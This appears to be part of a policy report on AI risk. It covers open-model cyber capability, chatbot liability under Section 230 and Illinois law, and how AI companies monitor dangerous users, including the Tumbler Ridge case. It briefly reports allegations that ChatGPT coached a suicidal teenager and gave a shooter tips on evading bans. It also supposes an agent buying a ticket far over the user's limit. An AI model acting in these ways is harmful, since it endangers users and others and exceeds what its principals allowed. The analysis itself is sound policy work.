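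A few months can be valuable if people use them. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model arrived about five months later. In one set of tests, the open model GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI had judged the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed US models.

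Six months is about four of CERT/CC's 45-day embargoes, which is enough time to write patches for many flaws. It leaves much less margin for installing them, particularly at organizations with old equipment that nobody updates. For a danger that no patch addresses, such as help with a biological weapon, defenders would use the six months for slower work like stockpiling medicines. The estimates also apply only while closed weights stay secret, because anyone who obtains leaked or stolen weights can use them without the delay.

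It is still uncertain how much harm follows when the delay runs out. By October 6, 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes in favor of open models, took this as a reason not to ban them. Later that month, many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed in widely used software. Lambert wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that these disclosures marked the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize". He also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like a sign that the system was working.

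Neither observation is strong evidence. A disclosure shows that somebody found a flaw, but that person could have been a defender using a closed model. The lack of attributed attacks is only weakly reassuring, because a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine leaves no record with Z.ai, and investigators who find malicious code usually can't tell which model wrote it.

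## Who is legally answerable for what a model does?

In the United States, a developer sued over harm from a model's output might avoid liability in two ways. It could invoke Section 230, which Congress wrote for services that carry other people's posts and which judges have only begun to apply to generative AI. It could also rely on a compliance safe harbor, if lawmakers create one for companies that meet safety requirements in advance. Illinois lawmakers considered such a safe harbor in 2026 before passing a different kind of law.

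### The test in Section 230

Section 230 protects an online service only if a lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. For AI, the difficult question is usually who provided the information. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is a provider of it. A post can therefore have two providers, and a service that is one of them loses its immunity for that post.

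Read literally, "in part" could cover a site that corrects a user's spelling. Courts have generally avoided this result by asking whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. If a user falsely calls a neighbor a thief and the site's software adds a missing comma, the accusation is still the user's alone, but the site makes its own accusation if the software adds that the neighbor has been to prison.

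### Hosting a post and rewriting an advertisement

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a defamatory review of a restaurant and posts it on a review site. The site had no part in writing the review, so it should have the same immunity as if the user had typed it by hand. The restaurant could still sue the user, and might try to sue OpenAI. The site's claim to immunity would be much weaker if its own chatbot had written the review, because the same company would then be both host and author.

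A host can also use generative AI to moderate users' posts. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a federal court in Northern California ruled in December 2024, on a motion to dismiss, that X did not lose its immunity by doing so. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), treats this as organizing users' content, which it considers safer than producing something new. But organizing content still carries some risk. Two federal appeals courts have protected algorithms that recommend users' posts, but a third held in 2024 that TikTok had no immunity for recommending a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child.

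The first rulings that a platform's own software may fall outside Section 230's protection have involved advertising tools. In *Forrest v. Meta*, Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness. In 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. It accepted that Meta might not be protected if its software contributed enough to the ads by adjusting their look to attract more clicks, and it treated the extent of that contribution as a question of fact.

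In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters promote a cheap stock and sell their own shares once the price rises. The investors said scammers had built their ads with Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates text and images from an advertiser's message. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defense. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' ideas, but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta". He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed the investors' account was true, and nobody has proved that Meta's tool wrote the false statements.

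On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a companion case about the same kind of scam. The plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, but he held that Section 230 protects a service that spreads a message somebody else wrote. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, compares the two rulings and describes what happened next. In June, Seeborg also dismissed *Bouck*, because federal securities law bars this type of state-law suit over false statements that lead people to buy stock. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, and that argument brought their case under the securities law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason.

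*Bouck* is therefore useful to future plaintiffs, but other judges don't have to follow a trial court's reasoning. Still, courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 immunity at this early stage when plaintiffs say that an AI tool contributed materially to unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's summary of an article by the lawyers Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen (2026). Seeborg's reasoning could also matter for jailbreaks. If writing a prompt doesn't make a scammer the sole author of the resulting ad, it may not make a jailbreaker the sole author of the model's answer.

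### A chatbot's answer and an agent's purchase

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan (2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*) that Section 230 immunity often survives when AI extracts quotations or snippets, as a search engine does. Chatbots usually compose new sentences, and she thinks text generated for one user looks much more like authored speech. As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether the immunity covers such text, and Crowell & Moring still described the question as unresolved in August 2026.

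Many of a model's answers fall between a quotation and a new statement. Crowell & Moring gives the example of an AI summary of user reviews, which a court might treat as new content. If ten customers falsely write that a restaurant gave them food poisoning, the summary "ten reviewers report food poisoning" adds very little, but "this restaurant is unsafe" turns their reports into a claim by the company that runs the summary tool.

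Purchases by agents are different because the complaint is about an action. If a traveler tells an agent to book a flight for less than $400 and it buys a nonrefundable ticket for $1,900, a suit over the extra $1,500 would not treat the developer as a publisher or speaker. Section 230 would therefore probably not apply, whoever supplied the information. The developer would have a better argument if the agent had relied on a false price on the airline's website, because someone else would have supplied the false information. This is a prediction, since the rulings so far concern words and images.

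The airline will also want to keep its money. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. The traveler may therefore have to pay the airline and then try to recover the loss from the developer, whose terms of service may limit its liability.

### The chatbot death cases

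The most serious lawsuits over chatbot answers concern suicides. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected, at that stage, the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

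Character.AI had not invoked Section 230 by October 2025, according to Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology. Furlong, who worked on the case against the company, took this as a sign that AI companies doubt the defense would work. This is weak evidence, because a defendant can omit an argument for tactical reasons. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia, so her case is unlikely to produce a ruling on Section 230 immunity.

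OpenAI has claimed protection under Section 230 in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach". In its November response, OpenAI mainly disputed the cause of his death. It said that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, Newser reported.

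At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). One judge will handle the questions the cases share, so a single decision on Section 230 could affect most of them. The plaintiffs rely on product liability, the law of defective goods, and allege that ChatGPT is "unreasonably dangerous", National Law Review reports in *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This lets them argue that they are suing over OpenAI's design choices rather than the publication of particular sentences.

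The proceeding was still open in October 2026, when the plaintiffs' lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued the company that week, following Florida in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially to parents. Section 230 is unlikely to help much against that charge, because a company's advertising is plainly its own speech.

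Even without immunity, OpenAI could win some of these cases. A family has to prove that a defect or carelessness contributed to the death, which is difficult when the person was already at risk. When someone uses a chatbot before attacking other people, a court must also decide whether the company owed the victims a warning. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it owed no such warning. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

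### The case for immunity

One argument for immunity is that a model learns from text other people wrote, the user supplies the prompt, and no employee of the developer chooses or reads the answer before it appears. Some courts treat an algorithm as neutral if it handles all content the same way. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Nolan that a similar argument might protect an AI platform that processes its users' inputs neutrally, though he thinks the statute's wording weighs against immunity.

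The practical half of the argument is stronger. Someone who can't afford a doctor may benefit a great deal from a chatbot's medical advice, but the developer earns almost nothing from the answer and could lose millions if it causes harm. A company that had to pay for every bad answer might refuse medical questions altogether. In 1996, Congress similarly worried that the threat of lawsuits would make online services delete lawful posts.

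A journalist who learned to write from other people's sentences is still the author of a false accusation, so the claim that a model only recombines other people's words is not a good reason to give its developer immunity. Immunity could also leave victims with nobody to sue. When Section 230 protects a platform, the victim can usually sue the person who wrote the post. But if a chatbot invents an accusation in reply to an innocent question, neither the user nor the people whose text the model learned from made the accusation.

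The concern that liability would make developers too cautious is stronger, but it supports a narrower protection than Section 230. Unlike a host, which can't rewrite its users' posts, a developer can test its model on thousands of medical questions and change how it answers. A developer without Section 230 protection also wouldn't have to pay for every mistake, since the plaintiff must still prove a case under ordinary law, as the *Bouck* investors discovered. A rule that held developers to reasonable care and protected accurate quotations from identified sources would preserve most of the useful answers.

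Congress could settle the matter but has not. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

### What Illinois SB 3444 would have done

Section 230 protects a company because somebody else is responsible for the content, but a compliance safe harbor can apply even when the company's own product caused the harm. SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI testified for in April 2026, would have created such a safe harbor for the largest accidents. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.

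The bill defined "critical harm" in two parts. The damage had to reach a certain size: death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The model also had to cause or materially enable it in one of two ways:

1. through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

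Under the bill, a weapon that injured 20 people would not have counted as a critical harm, although press reports often listed help with weapons as a third kind. If a criminal had used a jailbroken model to direct a $2 billion cyberattack, the attack would probably also have fallen outside the definition, because a human was in charge. The developer would then have faced ordinary liability, but could have claimed protection if an agent had carried out the same attack on its own.

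To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report summarizing its test results. It also had to show that it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk, so a developer that was only negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, would have kept its protection.

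The requirements for the protocol were loose. It had to contain a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, danger thresholds and security, but the bill did not say how safe a model had to be. A developer could black out trade secrets, and could skip both documents if it reasonably foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risk from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. Because the developer had to follow the protocol only before release, it could have abandoned its promised monitoring afterward without automatically losing protection. The monitoring section applied only to models the developer itself deployed, so a company that published its weights could have received the same protection while promising less.

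In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says the law typically doesn't consider state of mind when a company's activity is highly dangerous. Someone who uses explosives, for instance, may have to pay for the damage however careful they were. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". His opposition is unsurprising, since he has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, but the bill's text supports his view that companies would get a lot in return for very little.

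### OpenAI's reversal and the law that passed

In April, an OpenAI spokesperson said of SB 3444, "We support approaches like this because they focus on what matters most". Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI's witness, Caitlin Niedermeyer, argued for a national framework instead of a "patchwork" of state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

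In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had supported the bill's other aims and stayed silent on liability, and that some people had mistaken the silence for an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces the statement from the newsletter Transformer. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's praise for the bill's approach in April, which made no exception for the safe harbor, the bill's central provision. Still, OpenAI disavowed the safe harbor in public testimony and endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315, alongside Anthropic.

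SB 3444 went back to a Senate committee on May 22. SB 315 passed the House unanimously the following week despite opposition from several tech trade groups, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

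Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its central duties start on January 1, 2028. From then, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, publish the auditor's report with redactions and give the state access to it. The act also requires incident reporting. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Injured people cannot sue for a violation of the act, but it preserves their rights under other laws, so they can still sue a developer for negligence.

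The enacted law's safe harbor is much narrower. A developer may comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. The standard must match the Illinois rules on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and audits, whereas the equivalent provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard has violated the Illinois act. The provision spares companies duplicate paperwork but does not protect them from a victim's lawsuit.

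The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill from the same session as SB 3444, would have taken the opposite approach by setting out rules for suing developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A company that substantially changed someone else's AI system would have taken on a developer's liability. This rule resembles Buytaert's idea that responsibility should follow control, and it would suit open-weight models, which other companies often modify.

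A liability shield may come up again in Congress. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has called a federal standard that protects developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to unite behind, according to an article reproduced in the California State Senate's *In The News*.

### What each bargain rewards

| | Copyright host (section 512) | Developer under SB 3444 | Developer under the enacted Illinois law |
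|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Remove an item after a valid notice | Publish two documents and follow one of them until release | Publish a plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit |
| When | After a complaint | Before any harm | Before any harm, and every year afterward |
| What it gets | No money damages for users' infringement | No liability for critical harm unless it was reckless or worse | No shield from victims' lawsuits |
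| Who can check | The person who complained | A court, after a disaster | An independent auditor and the state |

Copyright safe harbor rules reward companies for removing material quickly, which sometimes leads them to remove lawful material. But the company has to act on the particular harm reported, and the person who complained can see whether it did.

SB 3444 would have given developers the same protection whether the danger thresholds they published were strict or lax. Requiring publication has some value, because companies must then choose thresholds, and outsiders can criticize them. But a developer with strict thresholds would have had more commitments it could fail to meet, so the safest legal strategy would have been to promise little and keep that promise. The enacted law has a milder form of this problem, because its auditors check whether a company follows a plan that the company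 itself wrote. However, a company with a weak plan can still lose a negligence suit, which gives it a reason to do more than the plan requires.

A better compliance safe harbor would set demanding standards and presume that companies meeting them had taken reasonable care. A victim could overcome the presumption with evidence that the company had ignored a specific warning, such as a jailbreak report. Companies would then have a reason to meet the standards and to keep addressing dangers the standards don't cover. Someone would have to keep the standards up to date.

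### Losses larger than the company

Lawsuits encourage safety because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The incentive weakens once a loss exceeds what the company could pay. According to Transformer, investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May 2026, and its annualized revenue was above $47 billion. An accident at SB 3444's $1 billion threshold would cost about 2% of that revenue. A company of that size could compensate the victims and would have good reason to avoid the accident, so the bill would have removed liability for a range of harms where liability could work well.

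Much larger losses are different. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company worth $900 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $9 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss to society is $9 billion a year. The company can lose at most its entire value, so its own expected loss is

$900 billion ÷ 1,000 = $0.9 billion a year.

A precaution that removed the risk for $3 billion a year would be an excellent investment for society. A company that considered only its own liability would reject it, because it would cost more than three times what the company expects to lose. The incentive to take precautions could be weaker still, because the company's shares might be almost worthless by the time victims tried to collect. A far smaller accident would exceed what a small startup could pay.

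A law requiring developers to carry insurance could help. US nuclear plant operators have a cap on their liability, but in return they must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. This guarantees some money for victims, which SB 3444 did not. Insurers may also inspect a company and charge more if its safeguards are poor. But they have little history from which to price an AI catastrophe, and none could cover a loss of several trillion dollars. Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that might easily have become catastrophes. This would give a company a reason to act while it can still pay, but it would not help if no smaller accident came before the catastrophe.

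Pressure to prevent the largest losses has to come mostly from tests, audits and penalties that apply before anyone is hurt. Illinois requires audits, but its penalties are small for the largest AI companies. With revenue of $47 billion a year, Anthropic would take in enough to cover the maximum fine for a first violation in about 11 minutes.

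## Can monitoring users find the danger?

Lawsuits and audits give an AI company reasons to prevent harm, but its staff still have to find the users who intend it. A company that hosts its own model can examine what people type, so it can look for these users much as a social network does. This works well against abuse that is repeated or matches something already known, but is much less reliable against one person quietly planning violence.

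### From written rules to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company deals with violent users of ChatGPT:

1. Usage policies tell users what they may not do. Threats, terrorism, weapons development and attempts to get around safeguards are all prohibited.
2. Automated systems scan conversations and account behavior. They include classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which looks for the fingerprints of known illegal files.
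3. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.
4. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
5. Investigators assess the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm. If they find an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

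OpenAI handles most cases, including bans for violence, without involving anyone but the user. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a similar mix of automated detection, user reports and action against accounts.

Companies also publish threat reports about groups they have banned. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a cluster of accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. Investigators traced AI-generated social media posts to a website with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index favorable to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people. Like a security advisory, a report like this helps other companies look for the same group on their own services.

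### Where the older methods work

Child-safety methods have carried over best. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic also uses hash-matching and classifiers to find such images when users upload them. Software can match a known image by its fingerprint, and the law specifies who should receive the report. Because possessing the image is already a crime, nobody has to predict what the user will do next.

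New images are harder because they have no known fingerprint, and people often disagree about them. In *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, a talk transcribed by Prithvi Iyer (2024), Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, recalled a test from his earlier years at Facebook. Twelve employees who had reported such material for a year separately sorted images into those they would report and those they would not. They agreed only about 40% of the time. Willner expects language models to apply written rules more consistently than tired people do, but still to make mistakes.

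The older methods suit fraud and influence campaigns because these campaigns need volume. A romance scammer writes to many victims, and a propaganda group runs many accounts, so reviewers have a pattern to find. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning both kinds of user, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). Some will come back under new names, but rebuilding accounts takes time, and each return gives the company another chance to notice them.

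Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half, according to figures collected in No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*. Users filed about 52,000 appeals in those second six months and won about 1,700, or 3%. The low rate could mean that the bans were mostly right or that the reviewers rarely change their minds. Neither the number of bans nor the appeal rate shows how many dangerous users Anthropic never noticed.

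### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account. Human reviewers decided that the user had broken the rules and banned the account. They also considered whether OpenAI should tell the police, but OpenAI did not see "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

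On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. CP24 (2026) reported that five of the dead were children aged 11 to 13 and that 27 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. After the shooter's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, despite its system for catching banned users who return.

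O'Leary's letter leaves out a disagreement inside the company. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that some employees thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and wanted to alert Canadian police. One lawsuit alleges that the safety team urged management to do so and that the company's leaders declined (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered telling the police, according to The Associated Press (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

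OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user may now qualify without mentioning a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. She also wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so some of this work probably came before the shooting. She did not say whether anyone had rechecked earlier bans against the new criteria. Accounts recently banned for violence are obvious candidates for review when a company lowers its threshold.

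The ban rested on an assumption from social networks, that removing someone from the service removes the danger. Banning a user who harasses people on a platform takes away the audience and the means of harassing people there, but someone planning a shooting needs neither. The ban did not change her intentions or her access to weapons, and it alerted her that OpenAI had noticed. It also cut off the conversation in which the company might have seen the plan develop. She could have moved to another company's chatbot or a downloaded model, but she only needed another ChatGPT account.

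MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) summarizes a *Mother Jones* article claiming that ChatGPT even gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban. The claim needs confirmation because the magazine did not describe its sources, as The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) pointed out.

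No one can know whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police would have received a report about violent conversations eight months before the attack, and they might have found no grounds to act. But they could have combined the report with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do.

### False alarms

The obvious lesson is to report more people. An invented example shows what that would involve. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. A detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It produces

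1,000 × 0.9 = 900 true alerts and

999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 false ones.

Only about one alert in 1,100 is correct, even though the detector wrongly flags just 0.1% of innocent users, because innocent users outnumber plotters by a million to one. The company could make the detector more sensitive, so that it caught 99% of plotters but wrongly flagged 1% of innocent users.

| | Original detector | More sensitive detector |
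|---|---|---|
| Plotters flagged | 900 | 990 |
| Plotters missed | 100 | 10 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1 million | About 10 million |
| Correct alerts | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 10,000 |

The change finds 90 more plotters and flags nine million more innocent people, or 100,000 for each extra plotter.

Human review helps a great deal. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the original million alerts, review takes about 83,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 40 people. A large company can afford that. Suppose these reviewers recognize 90% of the real cases and wrongly pass on 1% of the false ones. The police then get 810 reports about plotters and about 10,000 about innocent people, or about 12 for each plotter. Both 90% rates are generous, because some plotters reveal almost nothing to a chatbot.

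OpenAI's real numbers are much smaller. It made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI has promised safety reports every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures. It could also publish how many of the people it flagged but did not refer later turned out to be dangerous.

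### The privacy case against a lower threshold

Both sides can cite a Brazilian case from June 2026. A 36-year-old farmer had spent almost two months telling ChatGPT about what police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazilian authorities. Police arrested him on June 19, one day before what they believed was his deadline for the killing. The head of the local cybercrime unit said that what officers found at the scene supported everything OpenAI had sent them.

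The man denies meaning to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody and was released because the investigation had run late. Prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September, when BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) described the case. Brazilian law usually treats a crime as committed only once someone starts to carry it out, and the police were still trying to establish whether he had taken any practical step.

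The evidence was also incomplete, according to the lawyer, because OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies (Rijo). A reader can't easily tell a plan from a fantasy without knowing what the chatbot asked or encouraged. Experts make a similar point about context in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026).

Supporters of a high threshold can add that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting a relative may be looking for help, and may stop looking if they could be reported to the police. A novelist, or a woman describing her fantasies about an abusive husband, may also sound alarming. In some countries, a police referral could expose a user to a government that mistreats its critics.

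Police are already asking for chatbot records more often. According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the company received 75 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the first half of 2026. Emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. The numbers are small for such a large service, but a company that keeps more flagged conversations for investigators will have more to hand over.

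Giansante argues that the company should not choose the threshold. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and health professionals must act when a patient seriously threatens others. No Canadian law sets a similar duty for AI companies, and she thinks they will tend to stay silent if they face no consequences for it. *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code.

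A legal duty to report would have the advantage of making the rule public. But if the law punished companies for missed reports and not for needless ones, they would report almost everyone, and the police would face something like the million alerts in the example. Canadian officials and Altman reportedly discussed a better arrangement, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations before anyone decided whether to call the police. The company would then not make the decision alone, and the police would not receive every alarming message.

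### What a private conversation hides

On a social network, other users see a threat and report it, but no other user sees a conversation with a chatbot. Anthropic can offer a reporting button, but the only person who could press it is often the user Anthropic needs to catch.

Platforms also learned to judge behavior more than words. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, explains that a misinformation classifier might barely use the text of a post. It could instead use how fast accounts reshared the post, because coordinated groups leave a recognizable pattern. Private conversations with an AI have no resharing to measure. AI companies can still compare accounts with one another, but the essay argues that they depend much more on the content itself, which users can disguise.

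Each part of a dangerous project may also look harmless on its own. Imagine someone who asks one company's chatbot about the layout of a public building, asks another company's about its busiest hours, and uses a downloaded model for everything else. Neither company sees enough to worry about, and nobody monitors the downloaded model. OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognize warning signs that build up over a long conversation or across several. That helps when the person keeps using ChatGPT under one name.

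The two fields also measure success differently. A platform can reasonably aim to reduce the share of views that go to hateful posts, because the harm grows roughly with the total number of those views. If it misses one insult in a thousand, its users are still much better off. With mass violence, reviewers can have an excellent average and still miss one case that may matter more than the thousands they handle correctly. Monitoring users also doesn't help when an AI agent does damage that nobody asked for.

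### The practitioners' reply

People who have worked in trust and safety often object that this picture is out of date. They say the mature field spends much of its effort on how a product works and what its maker rewards, and that deleting posts is only one part of the job. *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025) discusses this change.

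Ravi Iyer worked on moderation at Meta, where his team could reduce hate speech to low levels because the company had defined it. But users kept reporting harm that the definition missed. For example, people often stir up hatred by publicizing a real crime committed by one member of a group, which may break no rule. Iyer concluded that writing longer rules would not solve this.

He prefers changes that prevent the harmful contact. A platform can make accounts private by default, limit how many strangers a new user may write to, or keep whole categories out of its recommendations if it can't moderate them well. He would also measure harm by asking users about it, because a comment like "Nice sweater" breaks no rule, but the person who received it knows whether it was bullying.

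The same thinking applies to chatbots. Iyer mainly advises AI companies to stop treating more use as proof of more value, because a product designed to keep people talking will flatter them and act like a friend. Sullivan, who runs an industry partnership on trust and safety, wants companies to examine both finished products and the models inside them. His group's framework, now an international standard, covers product development and governance as well as enforcement. Vykhrest wants a risk assessment of who might get hurt, and how badly, while a product is still an idea.

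OpenAI's latest changes partly follow this approach. Rijo reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even if the user shows no violent intent. It will also be able to end a conversation with someone who keeps returning to the idea of hurting another person. The first two measures avoid the false-alarm problem because OpenAI doesn't have to work out who is dangerous. They make answers less useful to historians, journalists and curious teenagers, but don't lead to police visits.

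Trust and safety practitioners are right that critics who equate their field with takedowns miss its most useful part, but their methods have limits with rare disasters. A survey can show how many teenagers have felt bullied, but it can't find an attack that hasn't happened yet, and the attacker won't answer honestly. Design changes lower the risk from people nobody has identified, but they don't help a reviewer decide what to do about one alarming conversation.

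### Who can delay a model?

Risk assessment before launch has little effect if the people who do it can't stop the launch. Vykhrest credits OpenAI and Anthropic with putting subject specialists on their safety teams, but Sullivan says AI companies tend to have separate groups for catastrophic risks, bias and accountability, and trust and safety. He believes these groups don't talk to each other enough and that executives don't give them enough attention when setting policy. He was speaking generally in a podcast and gave no examples, but the allegation about Tumbler Ridge would fit. If it is true, reviewers who couldn't get their leaders to approve a call to the police would probably struggle to delay a product worth billions.

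AI companies have ways to hold a model back. In a map of its safety work, OpenAI (2025) lists three internal bodies: the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee, made up of board members, could delay a release over safety concerns. Anthropic (2026) relies on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. It limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, which shows that it will sometimes hold a model back.

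These arrangements give authority to executives, directors and people who test models, but it is unclear from them how much influence the staff who review abuse every day have on the decision. Those staff may know things that tests miss, such as which refusals users have learned to get around or how often banned people return. They also have little job security. Frazier and colleagues discuss the mass layoffs of trust-and-safety workers at Twitter (now X) and Meta. A team that expects cuts has reason to be careful about which objections it raises.

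Companies could make this authority visible without exposing any user by publishing how often trust-and-safety staff objected to a launch or recommended a police referral, and how often executives overruled them.

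## What if the AI agent itself misbehaves?

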